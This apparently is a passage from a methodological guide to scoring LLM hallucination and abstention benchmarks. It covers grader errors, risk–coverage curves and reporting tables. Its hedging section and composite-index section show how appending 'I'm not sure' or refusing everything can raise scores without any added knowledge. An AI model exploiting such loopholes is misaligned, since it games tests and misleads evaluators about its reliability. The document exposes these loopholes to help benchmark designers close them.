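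Graders follow examples as well as rules, so a prompt's examples have to agree with its rules. Jackson and colleagues' prompt requires a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the answer key, but one of its examples accepts a height of 1.75 m when the key is 1.73 m. Another accepts "100.2 million" for "100 million", while a third marks "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the key is 28 million. Graders could resolve these conflicts differently.

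### Hedging for free credit

Suppose a model assigns one answer a 50% chance of being right and another a 30% chance. With an error penalty of 1, giving the more likely answer adds nothing to its score on average. The table shows how a lenient grader changes that.

| Reply | Grader's rule | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The likelier answer | Right or wrong | 0 |
| The likelier answer, with "I'm not sure" | Right if it matches the key, otherwise an abstention | 0.5 |
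| Both answers | Right if either matches the key | 0.6 |
| Both answers | Always wrong | −1 |

The second rule cancels the error penalty, since a hedged answer can earn a point but never lose one. If o4-mini had added "I'm not sure" to every answer on SimpleQA, its net score under this grader would have risen from −51 to 24 points per hundred questions.

Hedging can also earn credit twice if a benchmark checks for abstention and correctness independently. A model could end every reply with "I may be wrong" and get credit for its right answers on answerable questions and for "abstaining" on unanswerable ones. To prevent this, a benchmark should give each reply only one grade.

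The simplest defence is to ask for a separate final line for each part, containing either a single answer or "cannot tell". The model can discuss its doubts above that line, but the grader scores only the line. The prompt should also state how precise the answer must be, so that "the early twentieth century" doesn't pass as a year.

Requiring one final answer loses some information. A doctor may want to know that a model rates two diagnoses as about equally likely. A benchmark can keep this information by asking for a confidence figure in a separate field. It then has to score the figure, for example with the rule Wu and colleagues derived, or a model could state 1% confidence every time without penalty. Unscored figures are also unreliable. When Wei and colleagues asked models for their best guess and a percentage, the models consistently overstated their confidence.

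### Empty, cut-off and blocked replies

A model may return an empty reply because it reached its output limit while reasoning or because the connection failed, so an empty reply doesn't show that the model recognised the limits of its knowledge. Jackson and colleagues' prompt lists an empty response as an example of "not attempted", the same grade as "I don't know". It is safer to run the question again with a higher output limit and to report any reply that is still incomplete as a separate failure worth zero points.

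Cut-off replies can distort a comparison. Jung and Gonen tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. When they asked when invented terms originated, the model completed 99.8% of its replies at low effort, 51.0% at medium and none at high, so they left the high setting out of their results.

The model's hallucination rate on these questions fell from 55.0% at the low setting to 30.5% at the medium one, but this fall is also hard to interpret. If the 30.5% is a share of all queries, the model invented a date in about 60% of the replies it completed. If it is a share of completed replies, it excludes the half of the questions that the model didn't finish answering, probably including many on which it reasoned longest.

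The grading model can fail too. Kirichenko and colleagues drop a reply from their accuracy figure if the grader returns anything except "correct" or "incorrect". This does little harm if it is rare, but the benchmark should report how often it happens for each model.

If a safety filter blocks a question, the result doesn't show what the model knows, so the designer should count the block with policy refusals, not abstentions. Some services instead pass a blocked request to a fallback model, whose reply is a fair test of the service but not of the model named in the results. The designer can record which model replied and publish two scores, one for the whole service and one that gives zero points for every diverted question. Dropping those questions would be unfair to other models if the filter mostly blocks hard topics, such as medicine.

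### How well automatic graders do

Short factual answers are fairly easy to grade. Wei and colleagues read 300 SimpleQA replies, 100 each that the automatic grader had marked correct, incorrect and not attempted, and disagreed with it on two. In their check of 1,000 human answers, the grader marked 56 as incorrect, but 15 of those were right.

Detecting abstentions in longer replies is harder. Pan and colleagues report that AbstentionBench's grader matched human labels 82.3% of the time, but Kirichenko and colleagues, who built it, report 88%. Kirichenko's team labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to develop the grader and tested it on the other half. The table compares three candidate graders. Its last column is calculated from the published figures, which are consistent with a test set of 60 abstentions and 90 answers.

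| Grader | Agreement with people | Abstentions caught | Answers mistaken for abstentions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 83% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 75% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 77% | 2% |

Kirichenko and colleagues chose Llama 3.1 8B as their grader, which is the cheapest and catches the most abstentions. That choice makes sense for a benchmark that concentrates on unanswerable questions, but not for measuring over-refusal. If a model refuses 2% of answerable questions, the measured rate would be about 10% with Llama 3.1 8B's error rates and about 4% with GPT-4o's.

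These error rates are rough, since the last column represents eight, three and two replies. Kirichenko and colleagues also selected the replies to include a mix of likely grading mistakes, so the graders may do better on ordinary replies. Seeing the label probably also helps the graders on answerable questions.

Jung and Gonen validated their grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 120 replies with four human annotators. A test by Calderon and colleagues compares the grader with each annotator in turn, to see which agrees better with the other three. The grader passed against all four. Because an automatic grader is cheaper, the test gives it a margin, which Jung and Gonen set at 0.15, so passing doesn't by itself prove that the grader is as good as a person. But it did at least as well as the annotator in about 98% of the comparisons, which is strong evidence that it applies Jung and Gonen's definition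 of abstention much as people do. These results don't show how often the grader misses an abstention or mistakes an answer for one, which a designer needs to know to correct the published rates.

The wording of the grading prompt can matter more than the choice of grader. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers from three small models as hallucinated or not. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 271. The researchers then gave seven language models the same task with different prompts. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the short reference answer contradicts or doesn't support. Another used the human annotators' rule, which required a contradiction or a specific false detail. The table combines the results for all 900 answers.

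| Grader | Prompt | Agreement with the human labels | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Unsupported claims count | 57% | 381 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Only false claims count | 86% | 76 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Unsupported claims count | 86% | 84 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Only false claims count | 88% | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unsupported claims count | 64% | 216 | 108 |
| Llama 3 8B | Only false claims count | 68% | 26 | 260 |

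With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged about three quarters of the answers that the annotator had accepted, because it followed the prompt's definition, which counts "Paris, on the Seine" as a hallucination if the reference answer is only "Paris". Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have applied the same definition more loosely. With the second prompt, the two models gave similar results, but Llama 3 8B still missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations.

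The findings also support asking for a short final answer. Under the first prompt, removing extra material from the answers cut the share of acceptable answers that were flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. Even with the second prompt, the three best graders disagreed with the human annotator on 18–19% of the longest complete answers and 20–23% of those cut off by the length limit, compared with 4–5% of the shortest answers.

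Valjakka and colleagues label both right answers and "I am not sure" as not hallucinated. That suits their purpose of testing ways to detect hallucinations. But a benchmark that gave a point for every answer with that label would reward refusing everything, so a benchmark needs a separate label for abstentions.

### Correcting for grader errors

Suppose a model refuses 100 of 1,000 answerable questions. The grader catches 90% of the refusals and mistakes 5% of the answers for refusals. It therefore reports 90 real refusals and 45 false ones, for an over-refusal rate of 13.5% instead of 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general relation:

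measured rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Here c is the share of refusals that the grader catches and f is the share of answers that it mistakes for refusals. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen introduced in a 1978 paper.

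If c and f are the same for every model, grader errors shrink the gaps between the models' over-refusal rates but don't change their order. A model that never refuses would have a measured rate of 5%, so it would appear 8.5 points better than the example model instead of 10.

The correction doesn't work well with a weak grader. If c is 60% and f is 30%, dividing by 0.30 turns a one-point error in the measured rate into an error of more than three points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability. A corrected rate below zero also signals a problem, because it means the measured rate is lower than the grader's supposed rate of false refusals.

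### How many replies people should check

To estimate c and f, people have to label some of the replies. A random sample of 200 replies from the example would include only about 20 refusals, so the estimate of c would be very uncertain. But uncertainty in f matters more, because f applies to the 90% of replies that are answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers an alternative called PPI++. It starts with the rate that people find in the sample, then adjusts it for how the grader's verdicts on the sample differ from those on the other replies. Suppose people find refusals in 12% of 200 replies, while the grader reports 15% on the same 200 and 13.5% on 1,000 others. The sample seems to contain slightly too many refusals, so the estimate moves down:

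12% + 0.55 × (13.5% − 15%) = 11.2%

The weight, 0.55 here, depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the human ones and on the sizes of the two sets.

The table shows approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for a true over-refusal rate of 10%. The margins are for the grader in the example, with people checking a random sample of replies and the grader alone grading another 1,000.

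| Replies checked by people | Correction with c and f | Human labels alone | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±5.8 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 |
| 200 | ±4.5 | ±4.2 | ±3.0 |
| 500 | ±3.4 | ±2.6 | ±2.1 |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 | ±1.9 | ±1.6 |

A margin of 3 points takes about 1,000 checked replies with the correction formula and about 200 with PPI++. For a single model, the formula does worse than using only the human labels, except in the smallest sample, where the two are about equal.

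With the formula, a designer can estimate c and f once and use them for every model. For 20 models, that could take 1,000 checked replies in total, while PPI++ would need 200 from each model, or 4,000. But reusing the estimates works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on every model. In Valjakka and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 with the better prompt wrongly flagged 9% of Gemma 2 9B's acceptable answers and 27% of Mistral 7B's.

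Even a small difference in the grader's error rates between models can matter. Suppose the grader mistakes 5% of one model's answers for refusals and 8% of another's, and both models actually refuse 10% of the questions. If the designer uses 5% for both, the second model's corrected refusal rate is 13.2% instead of 10%. Before reusing c and f across models, the designer should check the grader on at least a few hundred replies from models with different writing styles, and use a separate sample for each model if the error rates clearly differ.

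## Comparing models at equal coverage

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. A program then withholds half the answers at random, which leaves 35 right and 15 wrong.

| | All answers given | Half withheld at random |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 35% |
| Wrong over all questions | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong over everything not right | 100% | 23% |
| Risk (wrong over answers given) | 30% | 30% |
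| Net score | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Two of the three rates called "hallucination rate" fall sharply, although the program withholds answers at random, whether they are right or wrong. Only the risk stays the same. The net score falls in this example because most of the answers are right, but random withholding raises it for a model that is usually wrong. Withholding half of o4-mini's SimpleQA answers at random would raise its net score from −51 points per hundred questions to about −26.

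*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* explains why this happens. Any single score over all questions must assign a value to abstention. An abstention counts the same as a wrong answer under accuracy, the same as a right answer under the share of all questions answered wrongly, and midway between them under the difference between these two metrics. Two models' scores may therefore differ because of how often they abstain rather than how well they choose when to abstain.

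The net score can still be a fair way to choose between two finished systems, but it doesn't measure how well a model recognises its own mistakes. In the paper's example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers, so we have to compare the two at the same coverage.

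### The risk–coverage curve

The method comes from selective prediction, the study of classifiers that can decline to classify. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) lists papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies, and calls the relation between error rate and coverage the risk–coverage trade-off.

To draw the curve for a model, a tester sorts its answers from most to least confident and calculates the risk after each one. Here are ten answers, seven of them right:

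| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 95% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 90% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 85% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 70% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 60% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 50% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 30% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

Each row shows the result of giving all the answers down to that row and withholding the rest. At 70% coverage, for example, the model gives seven answers and one of them is wrong. Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve.

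A reader can use the curve in two ways:

- **Risk at a fixed coverage.** At 50% coverage, the risk is 20%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning, reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.
- **Coverage at a fixed risk.** If no more than 15% of the answers may be wrong, the model can answer 70% of the questions. The curve is above 15% between 40% and 60% coverage, so the reader has to look for the last row that meets the limit, not stop at the first that breaks it.

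Comparing error rates at equal coverage suits a service that has to answer a certain share of questions, perhaps because its staff can handle only the rest. Comparing coverage at equal error rates suits a service with a safety limit. El-Yaniv and Wiener give the example of a system that must keep its error rate to 2% and cover as much as it can. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, by Geifman and El-Yaniv, describes a method that rejects enough inputs to meet a user's chosen risk level with high probability.

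The tester should choose the confidence threshold on one set of questions and measure the risk on another, because a threshold that happens to suit the first set will probably do worse on new questions. Low coverage also leaves few answers to count. At 10% coverage of a 1,000-question test, two wrong answers give a measured risk of 2%, but the true risk could be from about 0.2% to 7%.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarises the whole curve, and lower is better. It is the average of the risk column, which is 0.153 for the ten answers above. If the model's confidence were no better than random, the AURC would be 0.30 on average, the same as the risk at full coverage. If the model ranked all three wrong answers last, the AURC would be 0.065. AURC therefore depends both on how many answers are right and on how well the model ranks them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* instead joins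 the points with straight lines and measures the area below them, which gives 0.138 here. On a large test, the two methods give almost the same result.

Withholding a model's least confident answers usually results in lower risk than withholding answers at random, but the size of the difference varies a lot. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of models that moderate content, compares the two methods at 50% coverage. Using confidence instead of random withholding cut the risk from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, a reduction of two thirds, and from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo-2-7B, a reduction of less than a quarter.

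### Comparing one point with a curve

A model that decides for itself when to abstain gives a single point of coverage and risk instead of a curve. To compare it with another model, a tester can keep just enough of the other model's most confident answers to match the first model's coverage.

Even without confidence scores, we can sometimes tell which model is likely to have the lower risk at equal coverage. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% of the questions, and 54% of those answers were wrong. o4-mini answered 99% and got 24 right per hundred questions. Its risk at 48% coverage would be 50% if all 24 were among its 48 most confident answers, and 76% if its confidence were uninformative. To match gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would need 22 of its 24 right answers among those 48, so its confidence would have to separate right answers from wrong ones very well. gpt-5-thinking-mini therefore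 probably has the lower risk at equal coverage too.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* applies this comparison to three ways of training models to abstain. R-Tuning trains on examples labelled "sure" or "unsure". TruthRL rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. UCPO adjusts the value of an abstention during training. The alternative is to leave the original model unchanged and filter its answers by confidence. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. The filter uses semantic entropy, which measures how much ten further answers to the same question differ in meaning.

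| | Coverage | Wrong over all questions (calculated) | Risk | Original model's risk at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCPO | 15% | 4% | 27% | 20% |
| R-Tuning | 33% | 13% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthRL | 51% | 21% | 41% | 46% |

TruthRL is the only one of the three methods that has a lower risk than the original model at equal coverage, although it gives wrong answers to the most questions. UCPO has the lowest error rates on both measures, but the original model would have had a lower risk if it had answered just as rarely. TruthRL is also the only method that improves on the original in the averages over three small models and three sets of factual questions. Its risk was 26.9%, against 31.3% for the original model filtered to the same coverage, while UCPO had 32.0% against 24.6%, and R-Tuning 29.0% against 23.6%.

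At equal coverage, a model can have a lower risk because it answers better or because it chooses better which answers to withhold. The paper separates the two with a formula:

risk = e / c − G − D × (1 − c) / c

Here c is the coverage and e is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of answers given. D is the share of unanswered questions that the original model gets wrong.

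For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, TruthRL's coverage was 72.7% and the original error rate works out at about 40%. In percentage points, the formula then gives:

- Filtered original model: 54.7 − 0 − 32.6 = 22.1
- TruthRL: 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2

TruthRL was slightly worse than the semantic-entropy filter at declining questions the original model got wrong, so its whole advantage came from answering more accurately. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and dataset, the original model got wrong 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter declined.

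This result depends on the filter. With a weaker filter, based on the average probability of the words in the answer, the figure was only 59.5%, and TruthRL would have looked much better at judging its own answers. A comparison with a weak filter is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned when to abstain.

The paper's method is to train a model only to answer correctly and then filter its answers. When the filter was a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity, the method had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average. That advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, where the gap was 5 points; on the other two models, the method was worse by 0.3 points on average. These results are good evidence that the simpler method can perform about as well as TruthRL, but not that it is generally better.

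The comparison also excludes every question on which any method produced an unusable reply. Most of these replies came from the original models, so excluding those questions makes filtering the original models look better than it would in a real service.

On a test with unanswerable questions, a tester can match models' coverage on the answerable ones and then compare how often each model answers the unanswerable ones. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) uses this comparison, making questions unanswerable by replacing the passage that contains the evidence. On CoQA, a set of questions about short texts, the paper's method still answered 3.6% to 7.6% of the altered prompts. The comparison was much less informative on TriviaQA, where the method's own coverage was near zero even with the right passage. Nearly all the other methods, held to the same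 coverage, also answered almost nothing.

### Getting a curve when the model gives no confidence

The simplest way to get a curve is to ask the model for a confidence percentage with every answer. Only the order of the percentages matters, so general overconfidence doesn't change the curve. A model that gives 95% for its good answers and 85% for its doubtful ones gets the same curve as one that gives 70% and 30%. Ties are a bigger problem. If a model gives its highest percentage, say 95%, for half of its answers, every point below 50% coverage depends on how the tester orders them. The tester can pick among tied answers at random, preferably several times, and average the results.

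The tester can instead rank answers by how well repeated samples agree with them, which doesn't require the model to report anything. Asking each question ten more times makes the test about eleven times as expensive and allows only eleven levels of agreement, so many answers tie again. Such ties are probably why the semantic-entropy filter in the *Credal* paper could not lower its coverage to the required level and kept answering most of the altered CoQA prompts.

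Testers who can see inside a model can also ask it whether its answer is true and read off the probability it gives to "True", or they can train a separate checker. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on answers from Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. On TriviaQA, the trained checker raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. That is about eleven more right answers per hundred questions and slightly fewer wrong ones, so the checker is better even without matching coverage.

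Terven and colleagues trained and calibrated the checker only on TriviaQA. On another question set, NQ-Open, it still beat the simpler method, but it did worse than abstaining on everything under a score that penalises wrong answers. A risk–coverage curve therefore depends on both the model and the confidence measure, and a benchmark should use the same measure for every model it compares.

A tester can also run the test several times with different error penalties in the prompt, as with open rubrics, and plot one point per run. This works only if the model responds to the penalty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested penalties of up to 100 points on three sets of questions, including Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The models still answered almost everything, so the plotted points would have been close together.

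The same models scored higher when Wang and colleagues afterwards applied the right threshold to the models' stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, which is the score for refusing everything.

The models in Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric experiments responded more, but the two studies used different models, questions and prompts, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports another negative result, in which the risk and coverage of biographies written by gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b hardly differed between prompts with thresholds of 10, 50 and 90.

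Changing the tone of the prompt may work better than changing a number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), GPT-4o abstained on 72% of SimpleQA questions with a cautiously worded prompt and on 35% with a neutral one. The two prompts give well-separated levels of coverage, although the model may also change some of its answers between runs.

Retraining a model with different rewards for abstaining is an even less reliable way to get results at several coverage levels. TruthRL's coverage varied by less than five percentage points across three rewards in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate series of runs, coverage dropped abruptly when the reward was raised from −1 to −0.9, and raising it further had little effect.

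None of these methods can rank an answer the model didn't give. If a model abstains on 40% of the questions, a filter can lower its coverage below 60% but can't raise it. The tester can either compare all the models at the lowest coverage in the group or ask each model again for a best guess on the questions it declined. Asking again gives a full curve, but part of that curve is based on answers users would never see.

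### When the curve or its area misleads

AURC weights every coverage level equally, so half the weight falls on coverage below 50%, which may not matter to a service that has to answer most questions. It also gives a lot of weight to a few confident mistakes. A second model that gets nine of the ten questions right would still be penalized heavily if it were most confident in its one wrong answer.

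| | Risk at 20% coverage | Risk at 50% | Risk at 80% | Risk at 100% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (three wrong) | 0% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 0.153 |
| Second model (one wrong) | 50% | 20% | 13% | 10% | 0.293 |

The second model ranks far behind the first on AURC, although it makes a third as many mistakes. In a test with ten answers, a mistake in the most confident answer adds 0.293 to AURC, while one in the least confident adds only 0.01.

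*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a replacement called AUGRC. It replaces the risk with the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly, and averages that share over every level of coverage. A mistake ranked first then counts ten times as much as one ranked last, down from 29 times. The second model scores 0.10 and the first 0.11, so their order reverses. Dividing by all questions is fair here because both models have the same coverage at every step.

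Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image datasets, and the top three methods changed on five of the datasets when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. In one case, a system scored better on AURC despite being worse at both classifying and ranking its answers, because the other system made a few confident mistakes on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. A hallucination benchmark with errors in its answer key could misrank models in the same way, since a good model will often be very confident in a correct answer that the key marks wrong.

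When the curves cross, neither area is enough to decide which model is better. In the table above, the first model is better at 20% coverage and the second at 80%. Real models can show the same pattern. When the October 2026 paper added a probe to TruthRL's answers, the combination tended to do better than the paper's own recipe at low coverage on two of the three datasets, and worse near the upper end of the coverage range they shared. A designer who knows which coverages matter can compare the models' risk at one of them, or average the risk over that range only, as Traub and colleagues suggest for AUGRC.

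The area also doesn't show how often a model answers. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested several abstention methods on questions with accompanying passages. One method answered 79% of the questions when the passages were reliable, and another answered 33%. When a passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 42% and 13%. Their AURCs were 0.434 and 0.451, so a reader who saw only the AURCs would think the two methods behaved similarly.

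A curve based on stated confidence may not reflect the model's decisions about when to abstain. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, stated confidence was more closely related to whether the model would abstain than to whether its answer was right. A tester who asks for a percentage may therefore learn mostly what the abstentions already show. Wang and colleagues found that decisions to abstain didn't follow confidence when the penalty for wrong answers rose. The two findings are compatible, since a model could be least confident about the questions it tends to decline and still not decline more questions when the penalty rises.

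A curve built from stated confidence shows what a developer could achieve by filtering the model's answers. Users without such a filter depend on the model to choose which questions to answer. Plotting the model's actual coverage and risk on the same graph shows the difference. If a model answers 80% of questions with a risk of 30%, but the curve shows a risk of 20% at that coverage, its stated confidence is a better guide to when to abstain than its own decisions.

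## Reporting the results: which figures to print together

Most readers of a benchmark see only a ranked table, and the column used to sort it can decide which model looks best. In the copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from 1 November 2026, a different model leads on each of the three main figures. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy, and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate, which here means wrong answers divided by all questions not answered correctly. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

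| | Right | Wrong | Net score | Wrong over everything not right | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% | about 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% | about 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | at most about 49% | about 2–4% | at most 46 | 4% | at least about 4% |

(Argon's accuracy has an upper limit because its net score isn't among the top three.)

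Each of these models could be the best choice, depending on how heavily the user penalizes errors. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per hundred questions than Carbon and about 17 more wrong ones, so it leads if the penalty per error is below about half a point. Above that, Carbon leads until Argon overtakes it, which happens at a penalty of about 4 if Argon's accuracy is near the upper limit and at a higher penalty otherwise.

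From the published figures, a reader can work out how many answers were right and how many were wrong, but not how many of the remaining responses were partly right and how many were abstentions. Reporting the number of right, partly right, wrong and abstained responses for each model would fill this gap.

Counts also make mistakes easier to spot. An early-2026 copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard gives Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, although the model's November 2025 results imply 48%. The 0% is probably a missing value, and a count of wrong answers beside it would have shown whether it was.

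### A hallucination rate of 1%

In a September 2026 copy of results from the test's earlier version, by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, despite having only one billion parameters. Its rate was 1%, and the next lowest was 12%.

MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning) achieved a hallucination rate of 1% by hardly answering anything. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports a net score of −1 and notes that the model declined the vast majority of questions. It doesn't state the accuracy, but the net score and hallucination rate imply that, allowing for rounding, the model got between 0% and 1% of the 6,000 questions right, or at most about 60.

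Artificial Analysis calls abstaining the more honest choice, and compares the model's score of −1 with scores of −70 to −89 for other models under two billion parameters. That comparison is fair because a user is better off with no answer than with a false one. But a program that refused every question would have scored 0, so the few answers the model gave lowered its score by one point.

On the model's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, one user took the 1% as a sign of knowledge, asking why the model was beating much larger ones and suggesting that the result be advertised as state of the art. A reply, apparently from the developer, OpenBMB, explained that a small model can get a good rate by refusing often, so the figure should be read alongside the answer rate and accuracy. The user's mistake was reasonable, because a table sorted by hallucination rate does put this model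 first.

The rate can mislead even when a model answers a fair number of questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the model's larger successor, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and had a "non-hallucination rate" of 78%. About 70% of the answers it gave were wrong, which readers can work out because the post also includes the attempt rate and the accuracy.

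### Similar knowledge, different scores

In February 2026, *KGHaluBench* compared 25 models by asking each to briefly describe a person or thing and include three specified facts. A first check sorted the replies into abstentions, replies that broadly matched a reference description ("aligned") and replies that didn't ("hallucinated"). Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had the same share of aligned replies.

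| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 38.8% | 38.8% |
| Hallucinated | 30.0% | 58.7% |
| Abstained | 31.2% | 2.5% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of replies that weren't abstentions | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Weighted accuracy | 28.9% | 19.5% |

The gap in hallucination rates is 29 points when the denominator is all replies and 17 points when it excludes abstentions. The paper uses the first denominator in its text and the second in its results table, so comparing a figure from the text with one from the table gives the wrong gap.

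Llama's whole lead over Gemma in "accuracy" seems to come from abstaining. A reply can earn three points, one for each fact, and an abstention earns one. Abstentions therefore contributed about 10 of Llama's 28.9 percentage points and less than 1 of Gemma's 19.5. Without this credit, both models would score between 18% and 19%. These figures are approximate because the benchmark also adjusts accuracy for the difficulty of the questions.

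A model that refused every question would score about 33%, more than six of the 25 models scored. Printing that baseline next to the results would let readers judge how much of a 29% or 30% score comes from knowledge.

### What a composite rewards

A composite score can hide an abstention rule from readers who never look at the hallucination benchmark itself. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations into one figure out of 100. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%. Accuracy accounts for 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate accounts for 5%. In points, that is

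10 × R / N + 5 × (1 − W / (N − R))

for R right answers and W wrong ones out of N questions.

| Out of 100 questions | Accuracy | Non-hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Answers everything, 60 right | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50 right, 10 wrong, 40 abstentions | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The selective model correctly ranks first, but refusing everything scores the same as answering everything with 50% accuracy, and almost as high as answering everything with 60% accuracy. Five points can matter on this index. Raschka's gallery of model designs lists a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4 in November 2026.

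The earlier weights rewarded refusal more. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reports that accuracy and hallucination rate each counted for 6.25% of the index in version 4. A model that refused every question earned 6.25 points from the two combined, and one that answered every question earned less unless all its answers were right. If those weights still applied in May 2026, MiniCPM5-1B got about 6 of its 17.9 index points from not answering AA-Omniscience questions. Artificial Analysis' announcement presented 17.9 as the highest score for any open model of its size, 7.4 points ahead of the next.

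The current formula has a less obvious defect that affects the strongest models. It can lower their scores when they give more right answers and no more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 gets about 68 questions in a hundred right and 22 wrong, and leaves 10 unanswered. It earns 6.8 points for accuracy and about 1.6 for non-hallucination, or 8.4 in total. Suppose a new version answered those 10 questions correctly and changed nothing else. It would earn 7.8 points for accuracy but none for non-hallucination, because all 22 of its remaining failures would be wrong answers, so its total would fall to 7.8.

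The cause is the denominator. A right answer in place of an abstention shrinks the group of questions that the model didn't get right, so the same wrong answers make up a larger share of it. Dividing wrong answers by all questions solves the problem:

10 × R / N + 5 × (1 − W / N)

With this formula, the improved version of Fable 5.1 would rise from 10.7 to 11.7 points. Refusing everything would still earn 5, but the model that answers everything with 60% accuracy would earn 9 and the selective model 9.5. The formula ranks models in the same order as an error penalty of half a point would. If the designer wants a penalty of 1, the two parts need equal weights.

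The same weakness may affect other composites. In Artificial Analysis' *Methodik der Fähigkeitsindizes*, an index for finance work also gives "non-hallucination" on AA-Omniscience a separate weight of 5%. A model could earn those points by refusing to answer, though refusals are of little use to a financial analyst.

### A minimum table

A benchmark report can avoid these problems by including a few more numbers. The example below is for an invented model on a test with 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions. It starts with the raw counts.

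| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 310 | – |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 90 |
| Abstentions | 120 | 405 |
| Incomplete replies | 10 | 5 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

If the grader allows partly right answers, or if the model declines some questions on policy grounds, the table needs a separate row for each. It should give the rates after the counts and show how each rate was calculated, so that readers know the denominator.

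| | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of answerable questions | 370 / 500 | 74% | 70–78% |
| Risk on answerable questions | 60 / 370 | 16% | 13–20% |
| Over-refusal | 120 / 500 | 24% | 20–28% |
| Wrong answers on unanswerable questions | 90 / 500 | 18% | 15–22% |
| Net score | (310 − 150) / 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.12–0.20 |

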